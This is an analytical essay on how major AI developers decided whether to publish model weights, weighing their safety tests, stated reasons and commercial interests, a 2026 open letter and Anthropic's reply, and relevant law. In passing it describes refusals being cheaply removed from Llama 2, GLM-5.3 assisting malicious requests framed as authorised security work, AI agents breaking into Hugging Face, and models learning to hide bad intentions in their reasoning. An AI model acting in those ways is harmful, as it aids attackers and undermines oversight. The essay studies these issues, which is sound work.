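No major developer seems to have published a calculation that weighs the risk of misuse against the value of diverse alignment. Developers publish models, accounts of their tests, and reasons for their decisions, though the stated reasons are partly advertising. To compare their decisions, it helps to look at what each company released, what it tested first, what reasons it gave, and how it stood to profit.

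### Meta

When Meta released Llama 2 in July 2023, its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, argued that openness improved safety because more people could find and fix problems in the model. Before the release, more than 350 people, including specialists in cybersecurity and election fraud, had tried to get harmful answers from the chat models. Meta also tested whether the models could help with biological, chemical, nuclear and cyber weapons, and reported only marginal findings.

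Outsiders examined Llama 2, and one of their first findings was how cheaply they could remove its refusals. Zuckerberg's argument comes from open-source software, where someone who finds a flaw can submit a fix and most users want to install it. Meta and others learned something about later models from the scrutiny, but people who prefer Llama 2 without its refusals have no reason to install a fix.

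In an open letter a year later, Zuckerberg acknowledged Meta's commercial reasons for releasing its models. Meta made its money from advertising and did not sell access to models, so giving the models away cost it little. He also did not want Meta to depend on a rival's closed model the way its phone apps had depended on Apple's rules.

Meta's reasons for releasing weights could change with its business. Zuckerberg also said in 2024 that Meta would stop publishing its models if their abilities ever made that irresponsible, and in July 2025 he wrote that the company would have to be careful about what it opened. In April 2026 Meta launched its next flagship, Muse Spark, and did not release the weights. In August it released another model, Muse Glimmer, with open weights, and Zuckerberg urged the US government to lower the barriers for open models. Concern about misuse would explain why Meta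 kept Muse Spark closed, but so would a wish to earn back what it cost to build.

### OpenAI

OpenAI returned to open weights under competitive pressure. In January 2025, shortly after DeepSeek published R1, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company had been on the wrong side of history about open models. That July he postponed the release of gpt-oss for more safety tests, pointing out that the company could not take the weights back once they were out. OpenAI published gpt-oss in August after its malicious fine-tuning test. Two days later it launched GPT-5, a stronger model, without releasing its weights.

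OpenAI said that open models would help small organisations, poorer countries and anyone who needed to keep data on their own machines. Altman also said he wanted people to build on American technology based on "democratic values". The company stood to gain too, because a free model could draw developers away from Chinese ones. It would not take many paying customers from OpenAI as long as it was weaker than the paid product.

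This makes OpenAI's motives hard to infer. A company worried only about marginal risk would publish models behind the frontier and keep its best one closed, and so would a company worried only about revenue. In July 2026 an OpenAI spokesperson told Axios that open models were part of "democratizing access" but belonged within a national framework. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* reports that the company had not spelled out that framework.

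### Mistral

The French company Mistral was much less cautious at first. In September 2023 it released its first model, Mistral 7B, under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence, along with a chat version that it said had no moderation mechanism. It published ordinary benchmark results but no tests of dangerous abilities. A model of that size and date could do little to help an attacker, so the omission mattered less than it would today.

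Mistral presented its open models as an alternative to a handful of dominant AI companies, and later emphasized European independence more. It has not always released its models' weights. It sold its first flagship, Mistral Large, as a closed model in February 2024, but published the weights of Mistral Large 3 in December 2025. The weights of Large 4 were due in October 2026. Open models bring the company attention and business customers, who pay for hosting, support and custom training.

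### Moonshot

Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights. Within a day of its launch in July 2026, it passed Anthropic's Fable 5 on a popular ranking of web-design coding, according to The Wire China. It was the first Chinese model to lead that ranking. British and American government evaluators tested the model's cyber abilities before the planned release of its weights, but Moonshot had already set the date, so the results were unlikely to change anything.

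Moonshot's reasons are clearest from an earlier release, Kimi K2, in July 2025. Justin Wong, one of its engineers, wrote afterward that the company had wanted recognition, and that a closed service would have brought less of it. He also expected outside programmers to adapt and improve the software around the model. And he thought that publishing the weights kept the company honest, because anyone could run them and check whether the results held up without hidden fixes. This last reason concerns quality more than safety, but it is one of the few that describe how openness benefits the developer's own work.

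Chinese developers also have political support for openness. The day after Kimi K3's launch, Xi Jinping told a conference in Shanghai to seize a "rare, historic opportunity to encourage open-source", though The Wire China notes that he also warned about AI in the same speech.

### Z.ai's decision on GLM-5.3

Z.ai came closest to admitting publicly that a model might be too dangerous to release immediately. It built GLM-5.3 on the same base model as GLM-5.2, so every improvement came from post-training. In part of this training, the model practised finding security flaws in controlled environments. According to *GLM-5.3*, the company's model card, "cyber capability developed faster than we expected". The gains were largest in exploiting flaws. Z.ai reports that GLM-5.3 completed 130 of 869 exploit tasks within six hours of computing time, compared with 39 for GLM-5.2.

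On August 14, 2026, Z.ai launched the model as a hosted service and said it would withhold the weights for two weeks while it tested the model and strengthened its safeguards. It let only selected security partners use the most sensitive abilities, in controlled environments. Z.ai also opened a public ledger of 2,436 vulnerabilities that its models had found in 269 open-source projects, and offered to scan other projects for their maintainers.

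Z.ai said it was releasing the weights to help defend software. In its announcement on X, it wrote that a world with open attack surfaces also needed "an open shield". Axios reports that Z.ai also acknowledged in the announcement that it could not control how people changed or used the model once the weights were public.

The weights of GLM-5.3 came out on August 25 according to *GLM-5.3*, an analysis by the Italian IT company noze, and on August 28 according to Cornelißen's *GLM-5.3* (2026). The full model has 753 billion weights. GLM-5.3-Flash, which came out at about the same time, has roughly 320 billion.

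Reports disagree about the licence because the two models have different licences. Flash has the standard MIT licence, which lets anyone use, change and sell the software. The full model's licence uses most of the same text but adds a condition for companies that sell access to the model or fine-tuning of it. If such a company and its affiliates have revenue above $10 billion over any twelve consecutive months, it must pass a security review by Z.ai before any commercial use. Z.ai decides what the review covers and how it is done. Companies that only build the model into their own product, or pass requests on to someone else's copy, are exempt.

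The condition therefore applies to cloud companies such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google. These are among the hosts best able to filter requests and close accounts, while a criminal group that runs the model on its own computers has no hosting service to review. The clause could still improve safety if it made large hosts more careful. But it is also well suited to giving Z.ai a say over the competitors most able to undercut its own hosted service.

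Cornelißen concludes that outsiders cannot judge what the two weeks achieved. The model card gives scores for coding, research and hacking but no results from the safety evaluation. Later tests by Anthropic's researchers are not encouraging, since the published model helped with most malicious requests that they presented as authorised security work. The delay gave the security partners a short head start in using the model to look for flaws, although many companies take longer than two weeks to install a patch.

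According to eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* (2026), Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI said he knew of no Chinese laboratory before Z.ai that had publicly justified such a delay on safety grounds. Concordia had worked with Z.ai on a framework for managing the risks of open models. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts Z.ai's temporary restriction with the lasting ones at OpenAI and Anthropic, which require organisations to register to use the models most capable of hacking.

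Z.ai had strong commercial reasons not to wait much longer. According to the South China Morning Post, open releases had brought it users and investors, its shares had jumped when it announced that it would open GLM-5.2, and it offered the model at a tenth of the price of Anthropic's premium plans. But a Bloomberg Intelligence analyst quoted by eWeek called the company's finances "completely unsustainable". A company in that position may find it hard to give up open releases, the main thing that sets its product apart. Z.ai's warning about its own model also served as advertising, because customers could learn from it how capable the model was.

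One of Cornelißen's arguments makes the release look less risky. Even the most compressed version of the full model needs 217 gigabytes of memory, and anyone who can afford that hardware could always have paid about $20 for access to a hosted model. The argument holds for cost, but Cornelißen thinks the real change is that no provider can refuse a request, and mentions an open-source maintainer whose commercial model had refused to analyse a flaw in the maintainer's own software.

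### Anthropic

Anthropic has never published the weights of a Claude model. It reasons that outsiders could remove the safeguards, that nobody could monitor the copies, and that the company could not withdraw them. It tests its hosted models before launch and gives some of them only to vetted users. Anthropic sells access to Claude, so keeping the weights private also protects its revenue. It does publish some of its alignment work, including the principles it uses to train Claude, which anyone may copy.

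Customers of a closed model risk losing access to it, as happened in June 2026. On June 12 the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to Mythos 5 or Fable 5, even inside the United States. Khawam (2026) recounts in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that the company could not verify each user's nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for all its customers worldwide. Z.ai announced GLM-5.2 shortly afterwards. Fable 5 was in use again by July, but businesses outside the United States had learned that another country's government could switch off their assistant without warning. Anthropic's safety argument does not answer this objection, because its purpose is to preserve the power to withdraw a model.

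### The open letter of July 2026

In July 2026 these companies argued with each other in public. Kimi K3 had come close to the best American models at a much lower price, and the trade publication PPC Land describes reports that parts of the Trump administration were considering restrictions on Chinese models. On July 24, a group of 25 companies and organisations published Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), a letter against restrictions. Microsoft, Meta, Mistral, Hugging Face and the security company CrowdStrike were among the first to sign.

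OpenAI and Google signed over the following weekend. By August 3, the updated list in Microsoft's copy of the letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), had more than 270 signatories. Anthropic did not sign. On July 27 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied in a post that Anthropic published under his name.

Much of the letter is about business. The signatories argue that open weights let universities, small companies and public institutions use advanced AI without training it themselves. Open weights also create competition and free customers from dependence on one supplier. Amodei agreed with most of this and called open models without dangerous capabilities "a public good".

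He also wrote that Anthropic had never advocated a ban. He argued that forbidding American businesses to use Chinese models would not stop attackers, who are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. His greatest worry was that an authoritarian government might build stronger AI than the United States and use it for war or repression. He thought this danger did not depend on whether the models had open weights, and that the most dangerous model might be one a government kept secret. His second concern was other people misusing powerful models, and he thought open weights could add to that risk.

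The two sides agreed that the government should not ban open weights, but differed on whether openness makes people safer and whether a developer should have to pass a test before publishing.

### Defenders and attackers

The signatories conceded that developers cannot control weights after release and that altered copies are hard to trace. They answered that attackers will use advanced AI anyway, so "defenders need access to models with comparable capabilities". They added that many teams working with open models can find and repair more flaws, that closed models can also fail or be stolen, and that relying on a few of them creates "single points of failure".

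Amodei took the letter to claim that wide access is bound to favour defenders, and he disagreed. He thought it at least as likely to favour attackers. The letter is more cautious than his reply suggests. It says openness "may be" an important path to safety, and it never states outright that defenders gain more. But its case against restrictions is weak unless defenders gain at least as much as attackers.

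He worried, for example, that a capable model could help someone make a pandemic weapon much faster than anyone could build a defence. He cited Operation Warp Speed, the American programme to develop and supply Covid-19 vaccines. The United States authorised its first Covid-19 vaccine in December 2020, an exceptionally fast eleven months after scientists published the virus's genetic sequence. By then about 300,000 Americans had died, and vaccinating people took much longer. Better models in every laboratory might have shortened the design stage, which was already quick, but could have done much less to speed up trials, manufacturing and delivery.

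The example depends on models being able to give an attacker that much help, and the small trial with laboratory novices did not settle whether they can. Some defences, such as checking orders for dangerous DNA, also work without a vaccine. Still, the letter contains no reply to Amodei's biology example. Its argument about defence is almost entirely about cybersecurity, and defence in biology is far slower.

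The letter's argument is stronger in cybersecurity. A company can run a model on its own code, find a flaw and fix it before anyone attacks, and one repair can protect every user who installs it. Z.ai's ledger and Hugging Face's use of GLM-5.2 after the July break-in are examples of open models helping defenders. But closed models have helped them too, through Anthropic's programme for giving approved organisations access to Mythos Preview.

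The case for publishing weights therefore depends largely on who is left out of programmes like that one. A large software company can already get a strong closed model, so it gains little from an open one of similar strength. A volunteer maintainer, a hospital abroad or a team with confidential evidence may gain a lot. Criminals gain too, because no approval programme would knowingly admit them. If the programmes admitted nearly every serious defender and let some run the model privately, publishing the weights would mostly help attackers. If they reach only a few hundred large organisations, as a cautious company might prefer, the signatories' argument is much stronger. Neither the letter nor the reply gives figures.

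OpenAI has taken both sides of the question. Three weeks after it signed the letter, and three days after the GLM-5.3 launch, its president, Greg Brockman, warned that open models with near-frontier cyber skills would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* points out that OpenAI's own agents had broken into Hugging Face weeks before. The two positions are compatible if OpenAI supports open weights in general but not for the most capable hacking models, though the letter does not make that distinction.

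### Tests before release

Amodei proposed mandatory tests for cyber, biological and alignment risks before the release of any sufficiently capable model, open or closed and from any country. Less capable models, such as those from start-ups and universities, would be exempt. The tests would show whether openness made a particular model more dangerous and whether a safeguard such as removable modules reduced the danger. He thought China might cooperate, at least on biological weapons, because it would also suffer from an attack. He also called for tighter controls on chip sales to China and for action against large-scale distillation of American models.

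The signatories, by contrast, favoured "protections tied to real and demonstrated harms". Amodei also demanded evidence, but a test can reveal a dangerous ability while the developer still has the only copy of the model, whereas a demonstrated harm comes after release. Waiting for evidence of harm is reasonable for a closed model, because the developer can respond to what it learns, but it is a poor fit for releasing weights, which nobody can reverse.

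A rule that sets the same passing score for open and closed models would still be harder for open models to meet, because the two have to be tested differently. Testers can include a closed model's filters and account checks, since attackers will have to get past them, but they have to assume that attackers will remove an open model's refusals and train it further. The difference comes from what an attacker can do with the weights, though developers of open models might call it unfair.

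Anthropic has argued for testing in essays and has also supported legislation to require it. According to Axios, it backed a version of a Massachusetts bill that would require independent tests for catastrophic risks every six months and let the state sue companies that didn't comply. OpenAI endorsed a version without those provisions.

### The charge of self-interest

Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* reports that David Sacks, the Trump adviser who had used the Hugging Face incident to argue against limits on American models, accused Anthropic of using safety to defend its business. Constantin (2026), in *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta back open AI. OpenAI didn't*, similarly pointed out that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, the three large companies missing from the first list of signatories, led the market for closed models and would have gained most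 from a crackdown on open ones.

Amodei acknowledged that a ban would shield American AI companies from competition, but wrote, "that has never been my goal". His opposition to a ban is some evidence of this, since a ban would help Anthropic in the short term. His other proposals would cost the company less. Chip controls and action against distillation would slow its Chinese competitors, and Anthropic already pays for extensive testing, which smaller companies would find harder to afford. Mishcon de Reya, a law firm, considers Anthropic's concerns about cybersecurity credible but thinks restricting access could favour large AI companies without stopping sophisticated attackers.

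The signatories had at least as much at stake. Nvidia sells the chips that people need to run downloaded models, and Amodei wanted to stop it from selling powerful chips to China. Microsoft and Amazon rent out such chips, and many smaller signatories build products on models they did not have to train. The letter also defends distillation as a normal technique, which suits companies that learn from other developers' models. Fortune notes that Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, had called Chinese open models "excellent", which put him closer to Beijing's position than to OpenAI's or Anthropic's.

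The letter also committed its signatories to nothing, so OpenAI and Google could sign it and keep their strongest models closed. A company's interest is a reason to look for claims that others can check, though it does not make the company's argument wrong. Anyone with the hardware can repeat the independent tests of GLM-5.3. Checking the claim that openness helps defenders more than attackers would require a count of attacks prevented and attacks enabled, and neither side has offered one.

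### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act exempts developers of free and open-source general-purpose models from some paperwork, mainly technical documentation for regulators and for companies that build on the model. They still need a copyright policy and a public summary of their training data. The exemption does not cover models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations. Developers of those models must test them, reduce serious risks, protect them against theft and report serious incidents, whether or not they publish the weights. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a licence that restricts very large users does not count as open-source, so GLM-5.3's revenue clause would probably disqualify it from the exemption anyway. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January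 2026, applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. Developers must publish a report before releasing such a model and tell the state about critical safety incidents, and those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks. New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties from January 1, 2027. Neither state's law exempts open-weight models or forbids their release.

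No general federal ban on publishing or using Chinese open-weight models appears to have taken effect by December 2026. Some American states forbid DeepSeek's app on government devices, but anyone else can still download a model. In the summer, the administration considered sanctions against Chinese laboratories that it accused of distilling American models, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Chinese models should meet the same standards as American ones. Axios pointed out that the government had no detailed safety standards for American models either. American export rules generally do not cover technology that is already public. Khawam argues that export controls can still reduce the risks of open-weight models, but only if they are applied at the right points in the supply chain.

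### Where alignment diversity appears among the reasons

| Developer and model | Tests before release | Main reasons given | Commercial interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta, Llama 2 (open) | Attempts to draw out harmful answers; weapons tests | Innovation, outside scrutiny | Avoid dependence on rivals' models |
| OpenAI, gpt-oss (open) | Malicious fine-tuning, with outside review | Access, American technology | Win developers without giving away the best model |
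| Mistral, Mistral 7B (open) | Ordinary benchmarks | An alternative to a few dominant companies | Attract attention and business customers |
| Moonshot, Kimi K3 (open after a delay) | Government cyber tests during the delay | For the earlier Kimi K2: recognition, outside help, quality | Win users from more expensive American models |
| Z.ai, GLM-5.3 (open after a delay) | Two weeks of safety tests, results not in the model card | Defence of software | Win users; limit the largest rival hosts |
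| Anthropic, Claude (closed) | Its own and outside tests | Monitoring, safeguards, ability to withdraw | Sell access |

Mistral raised variety in values most clearly. When it released its first model, it called community development "the surest path to fight censorship and bias", which is close to Hartford's complaint that everyone's assistant had inherited one company's opinions. OpenAI also mentioned values, but Altman hoped that people around the world would adopt technology based on a particular set of them, which is an argument for spreading one alignment. OpenAI did allow for others in October 2025, when it published gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of open models that check text against any written policy the user supplies.

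OpenAI also said it released gpt-oss in the hope that researchers would use it to study how to monitor reasoning. It had not trained the model to make its written reasoning look acceptable, because such training could teach a model to hide bad intentions. In its Llama 2 paper, Meta welcomed the "diversity" of the people who would work on the model, but having diverse researchers study one model does not make the available models more diverse.

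In the July letter, the signatories ask the government to keep "the frontier plural". In context, this means many competing companies, and the signatories do not discuss whether those companies' models would have different values or blind spots. Their warning about single points of failure is closer to the argument about correlated mistakes, but it would support open weights only if the additional models failed in different ways. Evidence from Goel and colleagues and from Jiang and colleagues gives reason to doubt that they do.

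Moonshot and Z.ai do not include alignment diversity among their reasons for publishing weights. The Chinese models' looser refusals proved useful to Hugging Face, but neither company had offered this as a reason. Amodei does not discuss alignment diversity either. He grants that open models have value for researchers, and he treats alignment as something to test in each model before release.

People outside the large companies make the argument more often. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who advised the Biden White House on technology, told Axios that losing access to Chinese models would be a "big problem for doing research". The original aims of Apertus and OpenAssistant included different values or broader human feedback, but neither project produced a model near the frontier.

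The leading developers produce alignment diversity mostly as a by-product of decisions they made for other reasons. It can still be valuable, but they have little incentive to increase it by, for example, publishing preference data and earlier checkpoints with the weights, or avoiding training data written by a competitor's model. They can also stop producing it when their business changes, as Meta did with Muse Spark.
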